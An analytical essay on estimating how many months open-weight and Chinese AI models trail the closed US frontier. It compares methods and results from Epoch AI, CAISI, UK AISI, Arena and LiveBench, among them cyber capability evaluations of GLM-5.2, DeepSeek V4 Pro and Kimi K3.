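Claude models did better on SWE-Bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, found that two dimensions explain most of the variation between models. The first is roughly general ability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", is strong programming combined with weaker vision and mathematics.

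A single score therefore depends on the mix of tests. Adding more programming benchmarks would raise Claude models relative to Gemini models, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. A rating based on votes likewise depends on what visitors ask for. Votes can also form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and no set of ratings can reproduce all three results.

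A single scale is least suited to specialised models. Epoch AI warns that a model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field, and therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, meaning that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 160.

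CAISI also fits a separate scale for cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2 is about level with GPT-5.2 on the overall scale. On the cyber scale, it is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months after GPT-5.2. Its lag behind the American frontier therefore depends on the scale.

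## The gap between open-weight and closed AI models

Open-weight and closed models can be compared on a common scale such as the ECI, but measuring the lag between them also requires a definition of catching up. An open-weight model could count as caught up when its score is too close to the closed model's to tell apart, or only when its score is higher. In a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, this choice changes the average lag from four months to six.

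### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it scores 126 in the May 2026 edition of the ECI. Open-weight models came close 14 months after its release with DeepSeek-V2, which scores 124, and beat it after 16 months with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 129.

Llama 3.1 405B was also only a month behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2024 and that scores 130. Epoch AI treats the two as level and considers the gap closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Llama 3.1 405B could be 16 months behind GPT-4 and one month behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the closed frontier rose by only four points in the 15 months between those two models. At that pace one point takes almost four months, so a small error in a score produces a large error in the lag.

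The gap opened again with o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024. Epoch AI found that o1 scored 20 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond than Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, and 29 points higher on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It closed about three quarters of the distance between Phi-4 and o1 on the ECI, but still scored three points below o1. The best closed models that R1 beat, o1-preview and o1-mini, were four months old by then.

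### An average over scores

In October 2025, Epoch AI combined cases like these into one average. It plotted the highest ECI score over time for all models and for open-weight models, then measured the time between the two lines at each score both had reached. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 counted as level with GPT-4.

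The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI gives the lag as three months in its headline. The average vertical distance was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. These intervals are for the averages, and individual lags varied more, from about one month for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 14 months for GPT-4.

Epoch AI warned that the gap in late 2025 probably looked larger than it was, because it did not yet have enough results to score some recent open-weight models. It expected two of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, to beat the best open-weight model it had scored by October, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek R1. The May 2026 scores suggest that the gap was indeed smaller than it looked, although gpt-oss-120b, at 140.8 points, is slightly below the R1 update's 142.2. The best open-weight model at the time was a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had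 released in July 2025. It has 145.8 points, almost four more than the R1 update, which is about three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The missing scores affected only the end of the record, but they would have badly misled anyone trying to measure the gap at that time.

### A count for every day

Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May, it made this calculation:

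1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score released by that day.
2. Look back through the record holders and find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. Count the days since that date.

The lag is the time since the frontier passed the follower, averaged over the 148 results, with some allowance for noise in the scores.

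Epoch AI uses a technique called the bootstrap to decide whether one model is significantly better than another. It draws scores at random from its full collection of benchmark results to build a new set of the same size. The same score can be drawn more than once, so some scores appear repeatedly and others are missing. Epoch AI then recalculates every model's ECI score from the new set. It repeats this process many times, which gives each model a range of ECI scores.

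Epoch AI compares two models only within the same resample. This matters because an unusual draw can move both models' scores together. For example, if a resample contains many results from an easy benchmark, the scale may shift for all models, but the comparison between the two is still fair.

The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older record holder in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If it wins 80 of 1,000 resamples, or 8 per cent, it counts as having caught up even though it lost the other 920.

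This rule gives the four-month lag. The average score gap is 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. If the open-weight model must instead have a strictly higher ECI score than the record holder, the lag grows to six months.

The 5 per cent rule favours the follower, because it treats two models as level unless the data clearly show that the older one is better. An equally cautious rule in the other direction would require the open-weight model to win 95 per cent of the resamples, giving a lag of at least six months and probably more. Six months is therefore the better central estimate, while four months suits someone planning for the possibility that open-weight models are better than their scores suggest.

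The rule also favours models with few benchmark results. Their scores are very uncertain, which makes it easier for them to win 5 per cent of the time against a better model. Testing an open-weight model more thoroughly could therefore lengthen its measured lag even if its estimated ability stayed the same.

Epoch AI describes the gap of four months as slightly larger than the three months it found in October, but this is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind. The October figure covers almost three years and averages over scores, while the May figure covers five months and averages over days, a method that tends to give a longer lag. Four months is also well inside the interval for the October estimate.

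Neither estimate includes models that closed developers have not released, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore thinks its May figure may be too low.

### How far behind Kimi K2.6 was

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model in the May 2026 analysis. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.60. The table lists closed models it might be compared with, using scores from Epoch AI.

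| Closed model | Release date | ECI | Age on 20 April 2026 | Held the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 256 days | Yes |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 195 days | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 153 days | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.89 | 147 days | No |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | 130 days | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 150.94 | 124 days | No |
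| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 74 days | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 March 2026 | 148.74 | 34 days | No |

The frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level with Gemini 3 Pro, 153 days before Kimi K2.6 came out, which is a lag of five months. But Gemini 3 Pro is better by almost two points, so an analyst might prefer to count from a record holder that Kimi K2.6 had beaten. Counting from GPT-5 Pro gives 195 days. Someone who remembered only the famous models would count from GPT-5 instead, which scored only a fifth of a point lower, and would get 256 days, overstating the lag by two months.

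Kimi K2.6 also beat closed models much newer than these. One of them, GPT-5.4 mini, was only 34 days old, but it is a small model that never held the record. Closed developers release many models that are weaker than their best, so beating a recent one does not mean an open-weight model is close to the frontier. A closed model's age is informative only if the model led when it came out.

Crossing lags vary just as much. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to score 150, which GPT-5 had reached 256 days earlier. At a threshold of 151, the crossing lag is 153 days. Raising the threshold by one point shortens the lag by more than three months because no closed model had scored between 150.21 and 153.45 when Gemini 3 Pro set its record.

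The 5 per cent rule could shorten the lag further, because Kimi K2.6's score has a wide margin of error, from 148.4 to 159.3. If it won enough resamples to count as level with Gemini 3 Pro but not with GPT-5.2 Pro, its lag on the day of release would be 130 days. If it also counted as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag would be counted from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex in February and would be 74 days.

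The gap also depends on the day it is measured. On 19 April, no open-weight model had yet reached GPT-5's level, so the frontier had passed the best one 255 days earlier, based on ECI scores with no allowance for noise. Kimi K2.6 cut the gap to 153 days the next day. By 28 May, the last day of Epoch AI's analysis, it had grown to 191 days.

The score gap changed when new closed models were released. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points, but the time since the frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's score grew by only three days.

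### Seventeen benchmarks, timed separately

The May 2026 study that put DeepSeek R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview measured the lag on 17 separate benchmarks instead of a combined index. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, puzzles and long documents, among other things. Nine are public, meaning anyone can look up the tasks, and eight are private or mostly private.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured the crossing lag at a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. They plotted each lag at the date of the open-weight release to avoid the bias toward short lags.

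No benchmark covers every important model, and the gaps can distort the measured lag. If a benchmark omits the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first, the lag is measured to a later model and is too long, while omitting the first closed model makes it too short. The researchers therefore rejected the data point for any threshold where an untested model would probably have changed the result much. They also left out thresholds that no open-weight model had reached, and counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, even if it accounted for several thresholds. About 110 data points remained.

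An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, first judged whether to keep each point. The researchers sometimes overruled it, always to restore a point they thought it had excluded too cautiously. They published the reasons for each decision so others can check them, but another team could reasonably have kept a different set.

Open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The reasons for this difference matter for interpreting every other estimate. The most likely one is that developers of open-weight models fit them more closely to public tests.

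The public result agrees well with Epoch AI's range of four to six months, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because almost all the study's data came from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Errors in that collection could affect both estimates.

The result for private benchmarks rests on only six families of tests, because two of the eight benchmarks are versions of FrontierMath and two are versions of ARC-AGI. The researchers also found that only six of the 17 benchmarks had one independent evaluator who ran every model in a comparable way. Three of those six are private: WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons. The researchers run WeirdML themselves.

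Readers can easily misunderstand this kind of chart. One chart showed Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, about ten months behind on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and a reader asked how that could be right when the model was close to much newer closed models. The researchers replied that Kimi K2.5 had closed a gap that had been open for ten months, which did not mean the model itself was ten months behind. The lag was long because no earlier open-weight model had reached that low threshold. Kimi K2.6's 256-day lag at a threshold of 150 has the same explanation.

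Missing results also limited the study. The researchers had expected DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to narrow the gap more than it did, and said an official ARC-AGI-2 score might still narrow it further. CAISI had tested the model on that benchmark, but the researchers were reluctant to add the result because CAISI had run the models with different settings.

The study found a larger gap in reasoning than in other skills, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the difference may come from the privacy of the tests rather than the skill. Finding out whether open-weight models are further behind in some fields than others requires tests that differ mainly in subject.

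### Cyber capabilities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models released in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) and GLM-5.2 (June). AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities when it came out.

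The first part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do eighteen of them, while the eight hardest typically need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 also scores about the same as Opus 4.6 on CAISI's separate cyber scale.

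The second part used simulated computer networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

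DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. Its lag behind the frontier on this network was therefore more than seven months. AISI's overall range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2, the better of the two models, but understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on long attacks.

AISI considers the networks weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to get past a step or because it loses track of a long plan. This matters to defenders because, if planning is the problem, a skilled attacker who directs the model might get much more out of it than the test suggests. AISI also did not tune its set-up for open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

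An attacker with a fixed budget may face a smaller gap than these comparisons suggest, because the open-weight models are much cheaper to run. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts would help if failures were partly due to chance, but not if the model always stalled at the same step. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and the real costs may differ.

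The October 2026 cyber index from Epoch AI gives a slightly longer lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The two results are not directly comparable because they use different tests and one is several months newer. AISI also compares release dates, which gives the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, when the lag is shortest.

A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox users after a security fix was published but before it reached them in an update. The model turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders need to know both how far open-weight models are behind the frontier and whether those models are capable enough to make a particular attack practical.

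### Furniture and home computers

Epoch AI found a similar lag on a very different test, a benchmark of visual and spatial reasoning whose results it published in September 2026. Models answer questions about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

At the average pace of 5.2 percentage points a month, a follower seven months behind would score about 44 per cent when the leader scored 80. Progress was probably uneven, so the real gap in scores could be larger or smaller. Still, a buyer who needed help with furniture would hardly regard the two models as close substitutes.

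The lag also depends on who counts as a follower. The estimates above cover the best open-weight models, some of which are far too large for an ordinary computer. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A company that can rent powerful machines may therefore get a capability several months before a hobbyist can run it at home.

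### Whether the gap is growing

Estimates differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In the 17-benchmark study, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities has shrunk. In its internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months, compared with four to seven months in 2026.

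Both could be right, since R1 may have been closer to the frontier in mathematics than in hacking. But each trend depends on very few open-weight models. AISI's 2026 figure is based on two models, and Kimi K2.6 alone shortened the gap on the ECI by more than three months in one day. The gap can therefore appear to be widening or narrowing depending on whether the data end just before or just after such a release.

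Estimates of a single model's lag also vary by about as much as the supposed trends. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, four on AISI's narrow tasks and almost seven on AISI's simulated networks. A change of two or three months between estimates is therefore convincing only if the same people ran the same tests both times.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched them when AISI published its results. AISI warned that the short lags it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. It planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 once the company released the weights, which it expected at the end of July. Epoch AI's mid-October figure of a six-to-seven-month lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier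 of mid-March to mid-April, so it had probably not matched GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. If so, that crossing lag was almost six months and still growing, compared with the four months that AISI had measured on narrow tasks.

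## The gap between Chinese and US AI models

The leading open-weight models of the past two years, from DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.3, are mostly Chinese, and the closed models ahead of them are American, so the same releases also show how far China is behind the United States. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The newest model in the data, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Flash, came out on 17 December 2025, so the estimate dates from about the end of that year.

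For the United States and China, Epoch AI lists the models that had their country's highest ECI score when they came out. It then drops the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B for the United States and Baichuan1-7B for China, because the data begin in January 2023 and include no earlier models to compare them with. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for example, came out in November 2022, so LLaMA-65B was not compared with it.

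Epoch AI then counts back from each day and averages the results, as it later did for open-weight models. But here it treats scores within one ECI point of each other as equal instead of resampling.

The 14-month maximum is the wait from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. This wait strongly affects the average because it takes up so many of the days since 2023. Its length depends on the one-point rule. The Chinese model was presumably DeepSeek-V2, which came out that month but scores about two points less than GPT-4 in Epoch AI's May 2026 edition. With those scores, it would probably not count as level, and the maximum would be longer than 14 months.

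The rule for counting a match matters just as much at the end of the data. China's best model in December 2025 was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. That was 1.5 points less than o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so on 17 December China was eight months behind. If Epoch AI had treated scores within 1.5 points as equal, Qwen3-Max would have matched o3, and the gap would have been just over five months, counted from July, when xAI's Grok 4 took the record. Neither tolerance is clearly right, since the margin of error for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2.

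### CAISI's two assessments

CAISI, the US government's testing office, published two estimates of the gap in 2026. In May, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, because the model performed about as well as GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall, with performance similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On cyber tasks it lagged by four months, with performance similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

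The gap may have fallen from eight months to six more because the tests changed than because the models did. CAISI's May suite covered five domains, including abstract reasoning, which the July suite left out. That removed ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had scored 46 per cent and Opus 4.6 had scored 63. In the July results, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are within about two points of each other on all seven tests of software, science and mathematics. The only larger difference is on a set of hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and CAISI estimated 32 for V4 Pro.

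The disagreement between CAISI and Epoch AI is smaller than the difference between their figures. Both put a leading Chinese model of April 2026 (V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, Kimi K2.6 on the ECI) at about the level of GPT-5, which was then just over eight months old. But Epoch AI counts from the date when the frontier moved clearly past the follower's level, which for Kimi K2.6 was five months before its release.

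### What the trend lines can show

CAISI also fits a least-squares line to each country's trend, using only the models that beat every earlier model from that country. The lines start at o1's release, when frontier models began to reason. In May the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

In the July charts, CAISI shades a 95 per cent Working–Hotelling band around each line. This is a margin of error for the whole line, not just for one date:

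half-width of the band on a date = √(2F) × standard error of the line on that date

F comes from a standard statistical distribution and shrinks as the number of models grows. With eight models, √(2F) is 3.2, whereas an interval for a single date would use 2.4. The band is narrowest in the middle of the period and widens towards both ends, so it is less precise for the most recent months, which interest people most.

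According to CAISI, any straight line that leaves the band at any point is inconsistent with the data. A reader can therefore check a claim that the gap is widening, meaning that the American line is steeper than the Chinese one, by trying to draw two parallel lines, one inside each band. If a pair fits, the data are compatible with a constant gap, even if the two best-fitting lines drift apart. If no pair fits, the reader can conclude with at least 90 per cent confidence that the gap has changed. The minimum is 90 per cent rather than 95 because either band could miss its true line. A direct test of the difference in slopes would be more sensitive.

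The May chart gives little support to either side. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 observes that the two lines rise at roughly the same rate, with China six to nine months behind.

A slow change in the gap would be hard to detect. On CAISI's May scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If GPT-5 was also near 800, the American frontier gained about 54 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026. If Chinese models improved 10 per cent more slowly than that, the gap would grow by 65 points, or 1.2 months, over a year. V4 Pro's score alone is uncertain by plus or minus 28 points, or half a month, and each country's trend is based on only a handful of models.

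The bands also rely on assumptions that fit these data poorly. The formula treats the models as scattered independently around a straight line, but each record is higher than the last by definition. The bands also show uncertainty in the line, not the spread of individual models, so one surprisingly good Chinese model could land outside its band without showing that the trend has changed.

### Objections to CAISI's tests and position

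Some critics object to CAISI's choice of benchmarks. In May, CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. Three school mathematics contests together therefore counted as much as ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine main tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three contests and one science test, and lost on the other five tests. If all nine tests had counted equally, V4 Pro's lag would probably have been shorter.

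CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". People can still disagree about what belongs in the suite, since a buyer who wants help with mathematics has little use for hacking challenges. One of CAISI's charts is also easy to misread, because it compares DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lagged. This makes the contrast starker than it is across the full suite, which is what the eight-month estimate uses.

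Others distrust CAISI because of who runs it. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and its tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan include evaluating Chinese models. In an online discussion of the May result, one commenter wrote that a tester who overlooks faults in how certain models are run "can absolutely tilt the scales". The commenter added that they would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

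Chinese commentators also object more broadly to the motives behind American assessments. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimates that Chinese AI is three to 12 months behind. The editors' introduction calls the report a product of confrontational thinking and says that such talk of security threats ultimately serves to lobby for suppressing China. The estimate could be right even if the alleged motive is real, but a range of three to 12 months is too wide to be very informative.

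To run the Chinese models fairly, CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced their published scores on GPQA Diamond to rule out faults in its set-up. But GPQA Diamond consists of short science questions, so this check could miss a fault that appears only in long programming or hacking tasks. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones on cost, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

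The British government's AISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. This partial outside check makes a large error in CAISI's cyber result less likely, although the two institutes work together and both belong to Western governments. It does not cover mathematics or science.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman in the United States, has also raised concerns about CAISI. In August he wrote to the Commerce Secretary about its lack of a permanent leader. Khanna (2026) pointed out that Collin Burns, an AI researcher, was ousted four days after he took charge in April. He also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His letter is a reason to worry about CAISI's independence, but it isn't evidence that CAISI exaggerates China's lag.

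### Why a percentage is not a lag

Stanford University's annual report, AI Index 2026, seems to reach a very different conclusion. It puts the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the report describes the performance gap between the two countries as "effectively closed".

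The 2.7 per cent gap in Arena ratings has no natural meaning, because the percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. The leading ratings are near 1,500, so the gap is about 40 points. By Arena's formula, the odds that visitors prefer the American model are 10^(40 ÷ 400), or 1.26 to 1, so it wins about 56 per cent of votes. These odds depend only on the difference between ratings. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing them, but the gap would then be 8 per cent.

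A win rate of 56 per cent means that visitors only slightly prefer the American model. To turn it into a lag, one has to know when an American model first reached the Chinese model's rating, or at least how fast the top rating rises. If the top rating rose by 100 points a year, a 40-point gap would be a lag of almost five months. At 200 points a year, the lag would be less than two and a half months. The AI Index figure is therefore compatible with a lag of several months.

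It also measures something different from CAISI's tests. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. Two models can differ that much on hard tasks and still give similar answers to most questions visitors ask.

Bloomberg Intelligence publishes another percentage measure of the gap, based on scores from the benchmark LiveBench. The gap was 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it had fallen to 3 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

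LiveBench scores have a natural zero, so Bloomberg Intelligence's three per cent gap is less arbitrary than the percentage for Arena. But if the scores are read as percentages, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so comparing mistakes instead would have given a gap of 14 per cent. The trend is evidence that Chinese models gained ground on LiveBench, but a three per cent gap could mean a lag of weeks or of many months. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

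### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Opus 4.8 had been out for 49 days and Sol for seven, so by Moonshot's account China had nearly caught up. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested cyber skills.

scaling01 then estimated K3's lag in several ways:

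| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, from neighbouring American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, from trend lines | 2.9 |
| Estimated ECI, from neighbouring American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Estimated ECI, from trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking lag to Claude Mythos Preview, from the Chinese trend | 11 |

The first four rows all measure how much earlier US models reached K3's level, but the longest gap is five times the shortest. Much of the difference comes from which tests were used. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath's mathematics problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

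The ECI rows are based on scaling01's preliminary estimate of 155.5 points (90 per cent interval 153.9 to 158.2), which combines early results from Epoch AI with Moonshot's own figures. The interval is more than four points wide, about as much as the frontier gains in four months, so the narrow range in the third row understates the uncertainty.

The forward-looking lag in the last row is based on scaling01's estimate that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would score 161. China's trend line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with an interval of about nine to 14 months. The separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai rise faster than China's as a whole and reach it in just under nine months. These projections assume that past rates of progress continue.

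Government testers found a wide gap in cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

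K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated network where GLM-5.2 had stalled at step 11, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Each attempt stopped at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), which may have held back a model that uses a lot of them.

UK AISI and CAISI did not report a lag in months. Their overall cyber score for K3 came from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the scores for other models. The results are good evidence that K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 and behind the best American models, but weak evidence of how many months behind it was.

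### Qwen 3.8 and the models of late 2026

Alibaba similarly claimed that Qwen3.8 Max Preview, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, NDTV reports. That ranking implies a lag of weeks, but it is Alibaba's own, and developers have rated their own models too favorably before. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

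Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, tying with K3. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the scores as genuine but the model as probably narrower than its American rivals. That would explain why it is only three points behind on this index but six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

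By late November, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had grown from 3 points to 18. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Better American models account for some of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, adding some on which Chinese models do worse. Estimating a lag from the two gaps therefore requires scoring the same models on the same version of the index.

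Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. It cites tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Both could plausibly slow Chinese developers, but the article gives no calculation for the nine-month figure. It also presents Epoch AI's cyber estimate as a gap in general intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate covers only cyber skills, and it measures how long ago the frontier was at GLM-5.3's level, not how far GLM-5.3 trails a single new model.

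### Nationality and openness

Epoch AI notes that the gap between China and the United States closely resembles the gap between open-weight and closed models. Nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight, while the leading US models have stayed closed, so the two comparisons involve mostly the same models. Kimi K2.6, for example, narrowed both gaps on the same day in April 2026. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two estimates does not confirm either one.

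To separate nationality from openness, one would need strong models of all four kinds. Epoch AI's data from December 2025 contain these, with their ECI scores:

| Country | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | gpt-oss-120b, 139.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 |
| China | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 145.3 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 |

The American model is almost nine points ahead among the closed models, but the Chinese model is almost six points ahead among the open-weight ones. The American open-weight model scores 14 points lower than the American closed model, while the Chinese open-weight model scores no lower than its closed counterpart. Neither country nor openness therefore has a consistent effect on the score.

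This is probably because developers choose which models to release with open weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, a closed model that scored ten points higher. The gpt-oss-120b score therefore reflects what OpenAI was willing to release and understates what an American company could build. Alibaba, by contrast, had already released an open-weight model as good as its best closed one.

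Closed Chinese models are the best available evidence on whether the country's open-weight models understate its ability. So far they have added little to the Chinese frontier. Qwen3-Max came out two months after Alibaba's open-weight model and scored only 0.02 points higher. Qwen2.5-Max, a closed model from January 2025, scored more than six points below DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model released eight days earlier. Alibaba kept Qwen 4 closed in late 2026, but Tom's Hardware still named the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index.

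This evidence is limited because open-weight models are easier to test. CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which it could not do with a closed Chinese model. A Chinese company may also have an unreleased model that is better than anything it offers, as American companies do.

Among small models, which people can often run on their own machines, the leader may even be Chinese. In November, the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same score and had been out for several months.

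The gap between Chinese and American models will diverge from the gap between open and closed models if Chinese developers keep more of their best models closed. This already happens briefly when a company announces a model before it releases the weights. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights up to 11 days after the announcement, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's cyber skills. During such a delay, China has reached the new model's level but open-weight models have not. If the delay became permanent, the open-weight lag would keep growing even if Chinese developers stayed the same distance behind American ones.

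## Errors in AI scores and dates, and which way they push the estimate

Errors in scores and dates can change a lag by months, though some are too small to matter much. The 11-day delay before Kimi K3's weights came out, for example, would hardly affect a lag of six months. An error matters when it affects one side more than the other. If every model's score is five points too high, the follower still matches each of the leader's results just as late. If only the follower's scores are too high, the gap looks smaller than it is. Dating the leader too early makes the lag look longer, and dating the follower too early makes it look shorter.

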